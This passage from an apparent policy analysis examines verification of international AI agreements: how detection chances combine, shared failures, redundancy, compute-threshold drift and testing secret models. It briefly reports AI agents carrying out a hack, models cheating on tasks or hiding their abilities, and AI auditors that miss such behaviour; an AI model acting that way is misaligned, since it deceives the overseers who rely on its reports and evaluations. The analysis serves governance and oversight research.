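| Friedman | None of the three directly; checks can't keep a state in the agreement | A layered agreement built up gradually |
| Daley | Extra verification can do harm by narrowing the room for a deal | Limited monitoring of large training runs |
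| Koonin | Comprehensive controls are futile and can do harm | Narrow, verifiable agreements |
| Dodge and Hochberg | A treaty would not limit authoritarian states and would do harm | Export controls without China's cooperation |

The weak-link rule holds when a cheater knows how good the checks are, can choose freely among the routes, and can get what it wants by any of them. If a route is expensive or gives the cheater less, the rule is only an approximation.

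The other layers can still matter when the weakest one sets the total. In the example with three routes, the secret deployment held the total at 10%. If negotiators therefore dropped the search for hidden data centers, the chance of finding one might fall from 80% to almost zero, and hidden data centers would become the new weakest route. Extra spending on a strong layer may be wasted, but the layer itself still closes off a route. A strong layer can also limit what the cheater gains, because a state that can hide only a few hundred chips would struggle to train a frontier model on them.

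The claim that extra layers do harm needs separate evidence about how governments react to inspection reports and how negotiations go. An agreement with one very weak layer could still do no harm if its members knew about the weakness and kept up their other defenses.

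## How detection chances combine across routes and checks

A weak layer leaves a route open, but a state may not consider it worth taking. Supporters of layered agreements tend to start from the product formula, and critics from the weak-link rule. The two are compatible because the formula applies to the checks on a single route, while the rule applies to the choice among routes.

### Three routes in one table

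Suppose a state that has signed a layered agreement is considering three ways to cheat:

- an oversized run, in which it secretly trains a model above the compute limit
- an efficient run, in which it uses better algorithms to train a dangerous model below the limit and then conceals what the model can do
- a small undeclared model, which one of its agencies runs for its own purposes

The table gives an illustrative detection probability for each layer's checks on each route.

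| Route | Compute checks | Evaluation checks | Use checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversized run | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.80 |
| Efficient run | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.51 |
| Small undeclared model | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.10 |

The total detection chance in each row comes from the product formula. For the oversized run it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.80, well above the 0.6 from compute checks alone. But a state that only wants to avoid detection will choose the small undeclared model, where the total is 0.10.

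Raising the detection chance of the compute checks from 0.6 to 0.9 would increase the first total to 0.95 but leave the lowest total at 0.10. Raising the detection chance of the use checks on the small model from 0.1 to 0.4 would increase the lowest total to 0.40.

The zeros depend partly on how negotiators write the agreement. The efficient run has a 0.3 chance of failing the evaluation checks only because this agreement requires tests for any model with dangerous abilities. In Scholefield and colleagues' proposed conditional treaty, a compute threshold determines which models the auditors test. If the efficient run fell below that threshold, it would face no tests, and its total chance of detection would drop from 0.51 to 0.30.

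*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), shows how a verifier might strengthen a single row. MIRI, which has drafted its own international agreement, considers a state that splits a forbidden training run among many sites connected over the internet. The state can disguise the traffic between them. But inspectors who visit one site may find evidence that links it to the others, so each extra site gives them another chance to uncover the whole operation. MIRI thinks its methods together make it "highly unlikely" that the state could keep the operation secret. Even if that is right, the methods would not help detect an agency that has a small model and no network to discover.

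Time could help the verifier. If the verifier has a 0.10 chance of finding the small model in any one year, and the years are independent, the chance of finding it within five years is 0.41. But the years may not be independent. If the checks missed the model because only ten loyal people knew about it, they will probably miss it the next year for the same reason.

### When cheating is worth the risk

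A state also weighs what each route would gain it. With P for the total detection probability, G for the gain from undetected cheating and L for the loss if caught, the earlier condition for cheating to pay becomes

P < G / (G + L).

Suppose the state would lose 10 units if it were caught on any route. It would gain 10 from an undetected oversized run, 3 from an undetected efficient run and 1 from an undetected small undeclared model. Cheating then has a positive expected value only if the detection probability is below 0.50 for the oversized run, 0.23 for the efficient run and 0.09 for the small model. The totals in the table are 0.80, 0.51 and 0.10, so the state would expect to lose on every route. The agreement deters the state even though the verifier would miss the small model nine times out of ten.

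The margin on the small model is very thin, though. If its value to the state rises from 1 to 5, the state gains on average from cheating whenever the detection probability is below 0.33. At a detection probability of 0.1, the average gain is 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5. A weak layer matters when the route it leaves open is worth taking, which may change over time.

Baker and colleagues expect violations to get easier as manufacturers produce more and faster chips and researchers find more efficient algorithms. They doubt that any agreement could indefinitely prevent a particular dangerous ability from spreading. They think verification should cover the most advanced models, so that governments understand new abilities and can use them for defense before they spread. Defenses lower G. If a country protects its power grid well enough to reduce the value of an attack with a small model from 5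 back to 1, that route is no longer worthwhile, even if detection doesn't improve.

The loss is uncertain too. If other governments respond to only half the violations they detect, the state's expected loss on detection falls from 10 to 5. With the original gains, the oversized and efficient runs still aren't worth the risk, but the small model, which is the least guarded route, now is, because its break-even detection probability rises to 0.17.

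All of this assumes a state that cares about average results and knows roughly how good the checks are. A government that expects a rival to gain a decisive advantage might accept much worse odds of escaping detection.

### One failure that disables several checks

The totals in the table also assume that the checks are independent. Suppose that a common failure, one cause that disables every check on a route, occurs with probability c. The total detection probability is then

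P = (1 − c) × (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…),

where p₁, p₂ and so on are the detection probabilities when the common failure does not occur. The second factor can never exceed 1, so no number of checks can raise P above 1 − c.

If six checks each have a 0.3 chance of detection, a 20% chance of a common failure lowers their combined chance from 0.88 to 0.71. Adding fourteen more checks of the same quality raises it to 0.80, the ceiling at that rate of common failure. Halving the chance of a common failure would raise it to 0.79 with only the original six checks.

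*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. If ten safeguards each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, the chance is 10%, the same as with a single safeguard.

They compared seven alignment techniques, which are methods for making AI models behave as their developers intend, with seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They tentatively concluded that many of the techniques share the same weaknesses, though with notable differences. The comparison was theoretical and doesn't measure how often treaty checks would fail together. But one of the conditions applies to treaties fairly directly: developers may be unwilling to accept a "safety tax", the money or performance they give up to make a system safe. A government that was no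 longer willing to accept the burdens of an agreement could stop cooperating with all three layers at once.

Dung and Mai also argue that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique if it fails under different conditions from the others. The same reasoning applies to checks. Suppose a power meter detects 60% of violations. Adding a second meter that detects 50%, all of which the first also detects, leaves the total at 60%. Adding a whistleblower program that detects 20%, independently of the first meter, raises the total to 68%.

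Software engineers have tested independence directly. In N-version programming, several people or teams write the same program separately, and the computer uses the majority result. The method works well if different programmers make different mistakes. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, asked students at two universities to write a program that decides from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students wrote 27 versions and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers accepted it.

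The researchers then ran a million random tests and compared the results with those of a separate, heavily tested program. Six versions never failed, 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time, and all were right more than 99% of the time. Yet on some inputs, eight versions failed at once. If failures had been independent, the chance of eight versions failing together on any of the million tests would have been only about one in 5,000, even if every version had failed on 1% of inputs.

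The students had worked separately, but when the researchers asked which parts of the problem had caused the most difficulty, their answers were surprisingly similar. Supporters of N-version programming attacked the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. A follow-up by Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) suggested that minor differences in how programmers work would do little to reduce shared failures. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't establish independence at the very high reliability that life-critical software needs.

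Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that the method is attracting interest again because AI has made it cheap to write many versions of a program. Under a treaty, the United States and China might each write software to analyze the same power readings, but both programs might miss the same unusual workload. Deliberate cheating makes this problem worse, because a state would search for inputs on which several checks fail together, whereas Knight and Leveson used random inputs.

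### Whether extra checks can do harm

A common failure limits what extra checks add. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, went further and argued that extra protection can reduce safety. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, experts urged the United States to put more guards at its nuclear sites. Sagan, in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), warned that this could backfire in three ways:

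- Common-mode error: a new component can bring down the whole system. An extra engine helps an aircraft if another engine stops, but it is also one more engine that can catch fire. An extra guard might be working for the attackers.
- Social shirking: people take less care when they think others are doing the same job.
- Overcompensation: people who feel safer take more risks.

*With safety and security, more can be less* (Norman, 2004) illustrates shirking with NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because somebody had installed its switches upside down. More than 100 people had reviewed the spacecraft, and Norman suspects they missed the problem partly because there were so many of them.

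Treaty checks could fail in similar ways. A network tap is another device for a spy to hack. Model testers may not look very hard if they assume the compute inspectors would have noticed anything serious, and governments may neglect their other defenses.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepted that these effects exist and added others, such as tired guards on overtime and weaker background checks during rushed hiring, but objected that nobody knew how strong the effects were. In Sagan's model of shirking, a single guard is 75% effective, and each additional guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. With six guards, each guard's effectiveness falls to zero. Bunn recalculated the result under other assumptions. The table shows the effectiveness of the whole force, using the product formula.

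| What each added guard does to everyone's effectiveness | 1 guard | 2 guards | 4 guards | 6 guards | 9 guards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subtracts 15 points, from 75% | 75% | 84% | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| Multiplies it by 0.85, from 75% | 75% | 87% | 92% | 91% | 87% |
| Multiplies it by 0.95, from 75% | 75% | 92% | 98% | 99% | over 99% |
| Multiplies it by 1.2, from 10% | 10% | 23% | 53% | 82% | 99% |

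Bunn had two reasons for the last row. Guards who might run away if they expected to be outnumbered may stay and fight as part of a larger force. A larger force also has enough people to make sure nobody handles a critical task alone, which makes a traitor less dangerous. In Bunn's model, the benefit peaks at about ten guards, after which each guard becomes less effective.

The four rows lead to opposite policies, and theory alone can't show which is right. Bunn proposed collecting data from the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already stage with laser-tag-style weapons. AI inspectors could collect similar data. Baker and colleagues recommend that red teams, people who play the cheater, try to defeat proposed checks. If the red teams also varied the number of checks, the parties could learn whether adding one makes the people running the others less careful.

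Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* simulates all three of Sagan's mechanisms. Managers in the model hire guards whenever security seems too low, but their capacity to vet and supervise guards stays fixed. As the force grows, attackers can infiltrate it more easily. Security rises at first, then falls before reaching its target, so the managers hire even more guards. Only common-mode error produces this result by itself. Shirking alone wastes guards without reducing security, though it worsens the damage from infiltration. Overcompensation alone doesn't reduce security either, but it encourages managers to take on more risky work until they have no margin left.

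The finding about shirking depends on the simulation's assumption that a guard's effectiveness never falls below 55%, however many guards are hired. In Sagan's example, it falls to zero. *Redundancy and Reliability*, a short economics paper, finds that a larger team can be less reliable purely because its members rely on each other's effort. The simulation's remedy, increasing supervisory capacity along with the number of guards, seems sensible in either case. For a treaty, that would mean paying for people to vet new devices, examine their results and follow up on alarms before adding more devices.

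### What the checks on AI have in common

Checks on AI share at least three things that could fail: the inventory of chips, the host state's permission and the software that analyzes the evidence.

Most of the technical checks, and the tests of models, work only on chips that the verifier knows about. Baker and colleagues base their whole system on accounting for compute because other resources would be harder to track. Electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. An incomplete inventory doesn't disable every means of detection, because whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services could still discover the missing chips.

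The problem comes up even in *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a draft design for verifying AI work between rival states that tries to avoid trusting the other side's hardware. A commenter objects that the design needs at least chip tracking that both sides trust, because otherwise a government could build data centers without the verifier knowing. The author agrees that this is a very important problem, but leaves it out of scope and expects the solution to be more political than technical.

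In November 2026 the AI Futures Project made a broader version of this argument. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that AI companies regularly report how much of their compute goes to AI research, safety research and serving customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. Lifland argues that nearly all limits on the inputs to AI research, short of switching the chips off, would depend on these disclosures. Without them, a company could obey a limit on the computers that auditors can see and break it on the others.

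Lifland applies this to a rule that would make companies wait before using a new model internally, even though the rule doesn't mention compute. To verify the delay, auditors would have to confirm that no internal job was running the model, that work labeled as serving customers wasn't really the company's own research, and that they had accounted for all the compute. Lifland has medium confidence in the argument. It concerns rules for companies, but it applies at least as strongly to a treaty, since a state has more ways to hide chips than a company.

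Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how the disclosures might work. A company would log every job and its chip-hours, then sort the jobs by whether they help make AI more capable. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an auditor to verify. Dean and Larsen think this basic method would be unreliable if companies had a strong reason to cheat. With additional measures, they estimate that auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies made a serious effort to deceive them.

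That would be impressive, but it could still leave room for serious violations. In one of their estimates, Larsen and Dean (2026) consider a 15% cap on the share of compute used to make AI more capable. If the error were six percentage points of a company's total compute, the company could use 21% and still appear to comply. For a company with a million chips, that is 60,000 extra chips, far more than the small undeclared model needs. The 0.94 figure also isn't a detection probability, so it doesn't belong in the route table. Larsen and Dean published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they say they are not very confident in any given detail.

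Auditors would also share a definition of what they are counting, so any loophole in it would cause them all to miss the same work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose rules for deciding which work makes AI more capable. They consider the boundary too fuzzy for a perfect classification and would rather count some harmless work than miss work that speeds up progress. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a breakdown of its compute, and the company plans to bring in outside evaluators to monitor such figures, which may soon provide some experience to learn from.

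Suppose there is a 20% chance that the chips for an oversized run are missing from the inventory, and that none of the three layers works on missing chips. The total detection chance in the route table then falls from 0.80 to 0.64. Even a perfect evaluation check would raise it only to 0.80, because when the chips are missing, nobody would know there was a model to evaluate.

The host state's permission is a different kind of weakness. Inspectors need it to enter the country, interviewers need it to meet employees, and technicians need it to install and maintain monitoring devices. A government can withdraw it in a day, as North Korea did when it expelled inspectors in 2002. But other governments can see a refusal and treat it as a warning, and their satellites and intelligence services continue to work. Missing chips are more dangerous in this respect, because the remaining checks may continue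 to show no violations.

Analysis software could also fail without anyone noticing. Logs from thousands of chips are too long for people to read, so verifiers will probably use AI. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes an investigation by the testing organization METR into a hack by a swarm of AI agents. The agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word). METR spent roughly $400,000 on AI to help analyze them. It warned that its analysis agents were often unreliable and might have made errors that nobody caught. One model often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

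If the same model analyzes the compute logs, the test transcripts and the records of use, a mistake of this kind could affect all three layers. Using models from different companies might help, but the experiment with 27 programs gives reason not to assume that their mistakes would be independent. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests keeping the equipment that records evidence separate from the systems that evaluate it. If investigators later found a flaw in the analysis, they could then re-analyze the original records with a different system.

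### False alarms also add up

Each new check also adds false alarms. If three independent checks each have a 5% chance of raising an alarm over innocent work, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%. With six checks it is 26%. A verifier that applied three such checks once a year to 200 innocent data centers would expect false alarms at about 29 of them each year, compared with 10 if it applied only one check.

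False alarms can also share a cause. An unusual but legal scientific simulation might set off all three checks at once. Shared causes would bring the combined rate of false alarms below 14%, but would make three simultaneous alarms weaker evidence of cheating than they seem.

A rate as high as 5% is realistic. Hall and Thompson tested AI auditors on transcripts that people had labeled for misbehavior. When they allowed a 5% rate of false alarms, the best auditors caught nearly all the cases in which a model had cheated on its task, and about 80% of those in which a model had hidden its abilities. Catching more meant accepting more false alarms. Hall and Thompson consider such auditors very useful for estimating how common misbehavior is, but not for work that requires catching nearly every case.

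The verifier could cut false alarms by acting only when at least two of the three checks raise an alarm. If false alarms are independent, this lowers their combined rate from 14% to 0.7%. But the chance of catching an oversized run in the route table also drops from 0.80 to 0.34, and that of catching an efficient run from 0.51 to 0.09. The small undeclared model can no longer be caught, because only one layer could detect it. With the original gains of 10, 3 and 1 and a loss of 10, cheating now has a positive expected value on all three routes. To keep the deterrent, the verifier has to investigate single alarms. That requires enough inspectors to handle many false alarms and an agreement that lets them ask questions without accusing anybody.

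## Whether compute limits keep tracking dangerous capability

In the route table, compute checks could not catch the efficient run because the state trained its dangerous model below the limit. Training such a model below the limit may be impossible when an agreement takes effect, but it becomes possible through proxy drift, the weakening over time of the link between a compute limit and the capability it should restrain. Negotiators limit compute because inspectors can measure it, but the danger comes from what the finished model can do.

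*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from MIRI, gives two conditions for a training limit to work. Training advanced models must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and the models that developers can train below the limit must not be dangerous. Four developments threaten one or both conditions.

### Four sources of drift

Researchers keep finding better algorithms and training data, so each year developers get a more capable model from the same number of operations. The gains sometimes come in jumps. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, on its own cut the compute needed for a given result about sevenfold, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress.

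A developer can also use more computation when the model runs, by letting it work through a problem in many more steps or by having it try hundreds of times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari 2026) gives the example of an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations of training if the model answers in one pass, but perhaps only 10²⁴ with enough computation at run time. The EU's threshold doesn't count run-time computation, and neither did the American reporting rule that the Trump administration revoked in 2025. But Barnett points out that if dangerous performance takes a great deal of run-time computation, only large clusters can supply it, and inspectors may already be monitoring those.

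Distillation means training one model on a stronger model's outputs. The weaker model can gain abilities that took far more compute to develop the first time, so a limit that counts only its own training misses most of that compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists distillation among the ways around existing thresholds that no regulator can independently check, since regulators rely on compute figures reported by developers. An agreement that stopped the training of stronger models would also prevent developers from distilling new, more capable ones, but they could still distill those that already exist.

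These three sources can combine. According to *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025*, by the AI research group Epoch AI, the best open models that run on a consumer graphics chip are a year or less behind the frontier. That gap reflects more efficient running as well as more efficient training, so it doesn't measure drift directly, but it suggests how soon an ability can run outside the data centers that inspectors know about.

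Spreading a training run over many sites threatens Barnett's first condition, that the compute has to be in a large cluster, without reducing the compute that a model needs. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that a determined developer could exceed every existing or proposed compute limit by using sites too small for the rules to cover.

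Nobody has publicly done distributed training near frontier scale. The largest published run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, about a hundredth of what Rahman thinks is feasible, and the simulations extrapolate from much smaller experiments. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. Rahman expects chip registries, combined with whistleblowers, inspections and intelligence work, to make such training detectable again. Distributed training is therefore a reason to track chips well, but so far it is a weaker reason than the other three to doubt the limit itself.

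### How long a fixed limit lasts

Suppose a dangerous ability takes C operations of training today, the limit is L, and the compute needed for that ability falls by a factor of r each year. After t years a developer needs C / rᵗ operations. This reaches the limit when

t = log(C / L) / log(r).

If the ability takes 10²⁶ operations and the limit is 10²⁵, the limit has a tenfold margin. That margin lasts about 2.1 years (log 10 / log 3) if the number of operations required falls 3-fold each year, and one year if it falls 10-fold. The table also includes a hundredfold margin and the fastest rate in the literature.

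| Annual fall in the compute needed | Tenfold margin lasts | Hundredfold margin lasts |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 10-fold | 1.0 year | 2.0 years |
| 60-fold | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

Making the limit ten times stricter only doubles how long it lasts, a small gain for a concession that might be very hard to negotiate.

A limit that will eventually fail can still slow progress until then. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020. If algorithms also improve 3-fold a year, the two together are equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in compute. A binding limit would stop the growth in compute but not the improvement in algorithms, so progress that used to take one year would take about 2.5 years. If algorithms improve 10-fold a year, a year's progress would take only 1.7 years under the limit. Fast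 algorithmic progress therefore makes the limit fail sooner and reduces the delay it provides.

### What the estimates measure

Barnett cites estimates that the training compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The low figure comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) put results from many tests on a common scale and found a rate higher than earlier estimates but broadly consistent with them.

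The high figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. For each of several capability levels, it identifies the models that reached that level with the least training compute so far, and fits a line to see how quickly the requirement fell. The 60-fold rate, which implies that the compute needed halves every two months, is an average across those lines, with weights that the author chose subjectively. Some levels gave rates of 16- to 26-fold. In the online discussion of the paper, the author agreed that leaving out proprietary models without good compute estimates was a weakness, but expected the omission to make the figure too low.

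Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* says that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls several-fold each year, possibly ten-fold or more. It also says that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten, and that most of the progress may come from better data. A negotiator could reasonably plan for a yearly fall of between 3-fold and 10-fold, and should be ready for a faster one.

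Another Epoch AI figure, easily confused with these, is for the cost of reaching a given benchmark score. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that this cost has fallen 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another OpenAI model matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

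Roodman and Bye measured what customers pay to run a model, while Barnett's range concerns the operations needed to create one. The price can fall for reasons that have nothing to do with training:

- Chips improve. Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar* estimates that AI chips deliver about 49% more performance per dollar each year.
- Companies compete. Roodman and Bye found that prices fall at a rate of 75-fold a year just after models first reach a given score, but less than 5-fold two years later. They suggest that companies may briefly charge a premium for a new ability.

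*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that prices fall 5- to 10-fold a year and attributes only about 3-fold of that to more efficient algorithms. Prices can also fall while training compute rises. For example, a developer might train a small model for much longer than usual, which takes more compute but makes each answer cheaper.

Negotiators therefore can't use the 13-fold figure to predict how long a training limit will last. The figure matters more for the small undeclared model, because a state that hides a few hundred chips can get more work out of them as models need less compute to run. Both kinds of estimate also rely on general tests, such as science questions and mathematics problems. The compute needed for a particular dangerous ability, such as helping to design a weapon, might fall faster or slower.

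### Lowering the limit

The parties could respond to drift by lowering the limit at the same rate, and the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let them change its thresholds after it takes effect. But each reduction would require inspectors to find smaller groups of chips. The draft would require monitoring for any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If that limit is right at the start and the compute needed for a given capability falls 3-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to about five chips after one year and one chip after two and a half years. With a 10-fold annual fall, it would reach one chip in about 14 months.

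Barnett thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Scher and colleagues doubt that governments could monitor everyone's computers and think it would be wrong to try. Lowering the compute limit can therefore keep it effective for longer, but not indefinitely.

Regulators may also face pressure to raise a limit. As companies train larger models, a fixed threshold covers more of them, including some that nobody considers especially risky. Ansari's paper on hardware reports a recommendation to raise the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations and review it periodically. Raising the threshold may make sense for a law that singles out the largest models, but it would be a change in the wrong direction for a limit meant to prevent a fixed level of dangerous capability.

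Plan A's US-China deal sets a ceiling on capability that rises gradually. Better algorithms don't make the ceiling out of date, because it limits what models can do, but it depends heavily on tests to measure that. According to Astral Codex Ten, the plan's research transparency would let any company with the same compute build a comparable model. A secret project that had hidden enough chips could do the same.

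### Restricting research

If better algorithms cause much of the drift, governments could try to slow the research that produces them. Scher and colleagues at MIRI propose this in their draft agreement from November 2025. The agreement aims to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues think this could take decades.

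Scher and colleagues draft an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, while smaller runs would need neither. The coalition would locate existing AI chips and move clusters of more than 16 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. People could continue to use existing models. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times as much compute as the draft would allow. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

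Even these limits would not last without controls on research. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of three each year, developers could match today's 10²⁴-operation models after 4.2 years with a run of 10²² operations, which would not require permission. If it fell by a factor of ten each year, this would take two years. Scher and colleagues also worry about sudden jumps like the transformer, which would give inspectors little warning, and about new approaches to AI that might need far less compute. They would therefore prohibit research that advances general AI capabilities or makes the agreement harder to verify, while trying to leave specialized uses such as self-driving cars alone.

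Limits on compute could slow research, since researchers need chips for experiments, but *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) gives little support for relying on a compute cap alone. It examines 36 innovations in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and finds that researchers limited to eight H100 chips could still have developed about half of them. The study counts only published experiments, so it misses failed attempts and much of the later work needed to confirm that an idea works at scale. It also finds that the compute used for significant innovations has more than doubled each year, so a cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research.

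Restricting research would be a large sacrifice. Scher and colleagues accept that banning research is normally a bad idea, that their proposed agreement would mean giving up useful AI, and that governments could abuse the power to monitor researchers. They also say the political will for the agreement doesn't exist today.

The benefit could also be large. Rahman assumes, after corresponding with Scher and colleagues, that algorithms would still improve by about 50% a year under the draft agreement. At that rate, a tenfold margin would last 5.7 years, compared with 2.1 years at the lowest estimate of today's rate. The 50% figure depends on how well the restrictions would work, and compliance would be difficult to verify.

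### Twenty-eight ways to verify a research ban

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 mechanisms for that purpose. Five of them, such as educating researchers about the rules, aren't verification in the usual sense.

| Target | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects | 8 | Whistleblowers, intelligence work, interviews, sting operations |
| Declared organizations | 12 | Automated review of code, resident auditors, tests for unexplained gains in capability |
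| Known chips | 5 | Review of training code for new methods, monitoring what models are working on |
| Spread of technology | 3 | Keeping advanced models and algorithms from spreading |

Several features of AI research would help inspectors. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance the frontier. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers eventually need more chips. Criminal penalties would also discourage most people. Scher informally estimates that research effort would fall to 1–10% of its previous level, but calls the figure speculative.

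The compute limit and the research ban reinforce each other especially well when inspectors review the training code run in large data centers. Suppose a secret laboratory uses eight chips to discover a method that cuts training compute by half. To get the full benefit, the state wants to use the method in a large data center, where inspectors check the code for unfamiliar methods. Even if the laboratory hides the discovery, the state can't easily use it on monitored chips.

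The review doesn't help if the state has a secret data center, which Scher considers the hardest problem. Scher also knows of no reliable way to find every cluster as small as eight chips in the world. Scher expects that AI systems may be able to do most AI research themselves within several years. That would make the problem worse, because a secret project would then need chips but few human experts. The research ban helps the compute limit track dangerous capability for longer, but much of the ban's verification depends on the same inventory of chips.

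### The limit as a trigger for testing

The EU uses its 10²⁵ FLOP threshold to trigger further assessment, not to ban models. Ansari's *Beyond Training* supports using compute as a first screen for models that deserve attention, but argues that compute isn't enough by itself.

A testing trigger can be set much lower than a ban, because a developer who crosses it faces a test rather than the end of the project. Suppose an agreement banned training above 10²⁵ operations and required tests above 10²³. If the compute needed to train a given dangerous model fell 3-fold each year, the model would drop below the testing threshold 4.2 years after it dropped below the ban. In exchange for that extra time, testers would have to examine many harmless models. If the parties never revised the trigger, developers would still eventually be able to train the dangerous model without a test.

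### Whether the other layers catch what compute misses

The answer depends mostly on whether anyone outside the project knows that the model exists.

Tests can catch the danger if a company openly trains an efficient model below the compute limit, provided that the duty to test doesn't begin at the same limit. An agreement could require tests for every widely used model, for any model that scores above a set mark on a standard exam, and for a random sample of the rest. The evaluation layer would then back up the compute layer. Scher also suggests testing models for unexplained gains. If an agreement has frozen compute and research, models shouldn't get much better, so a large improvement suggests that someone has broken the rules. The result would only justify an investigation, because researchers can't yet reliably predict a model's abilities from the resources that went into it.

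Scher acknowledges that testers have nothing to examine if a state trains the same model in secret. The use layer doesn't help much either. Ansari found that 15 of 20 mechanisms for monitoring or controlling models at run time rely on technology already in commercial use, but judged none of the 20 adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. That leaves whistleblowers and foreign intelligence services, which would have less to find as the number of chips and people involved fell.

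The use layer would also be harder to enforce than the compute layer. Barnett estimates that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. The largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If compute checks missed a dangerous model, inspectors would have to find much smaller groups of chips to control its use.

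The other layers therefore depend on compute checks to find hidden projects, and can replace those checks only for models that developers declare. That substitution becomes less useful as drift lets a run that once needed a large, visible cluster fit on a small, hidden one. Tests are most valuable before then, because they can measure the drift. Suppose testers find that a declared model trained with 10²³ operations has a dangerous ability that took 10²⁴ a year earlier. The parties would then have evidence that they should lower the limit tenfold, while most of the chips that can train such a model are still in data centers that inspectors know about.

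## Whether evaluation and use obligations can be verified

Tests can show that a compute limit needs lowering, but only if the other parties believe the results. Suppose a state reports that its newest model failed every question about making nerve agents and may therefore go on sale. The result may not be authentic, meaning that nobody really ran the agreed test on the declared model. The state may have tested an older, weaker model or made up the result. Even an authentic result may not be valid, meaning that it doesn't show what the model can or will do. The questions may have been too easy, or the setup may have kept the model from doing its best.

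A test exposes a dangerous model only if every stage works, so the chances multiply. In the route table, the evaluation checks had a 0.3 chance of exposing an efficient run. That could be the product of a 0.75 chance that the model reaches the testers, a 0.8 chance that they test the real one, and a 0.5 chance that the test reveals the dangerous ability. If the testers were certain to test the real model, the total would rise to about 0.38. If the test instead had a 0.9 chance of revealing the ability, the total would rise to 0.54.

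The authenticity of evaluation results is probably easier to improve than their validity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes securing evaluations as a set of mostly narrow technical problems, and making them effective as "a complex and long-term scientific endeavor". Even a result that is both authentic and valid may be of limited use. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier who confirms that a model scores below a set threshold still needs a separate analysis of whether the threshold is related to the danger.

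### Testing a secret model

A developer won't want to hand over its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who has them can run the model. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, gives two reasons for the tester to keep its questions secret too: a test of what a model knows about biological weapons may contain dangerous knowledge, and a state that has seen the questions can train its model to pass the test.

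Confidential computing is meant to protect both secrets. It uses an enclave, a sealed-off part of a computer whose memory even the computer's owner can't read. The process has four main steps:

1. The enclave computes a hash of each piece of software that it loads. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and it changes if anything in the file changes.
2. The chip signs the hashes with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed to run.
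3. If everything matches, the developer sends in the weights and the tester sends in the questions, both encrypted.
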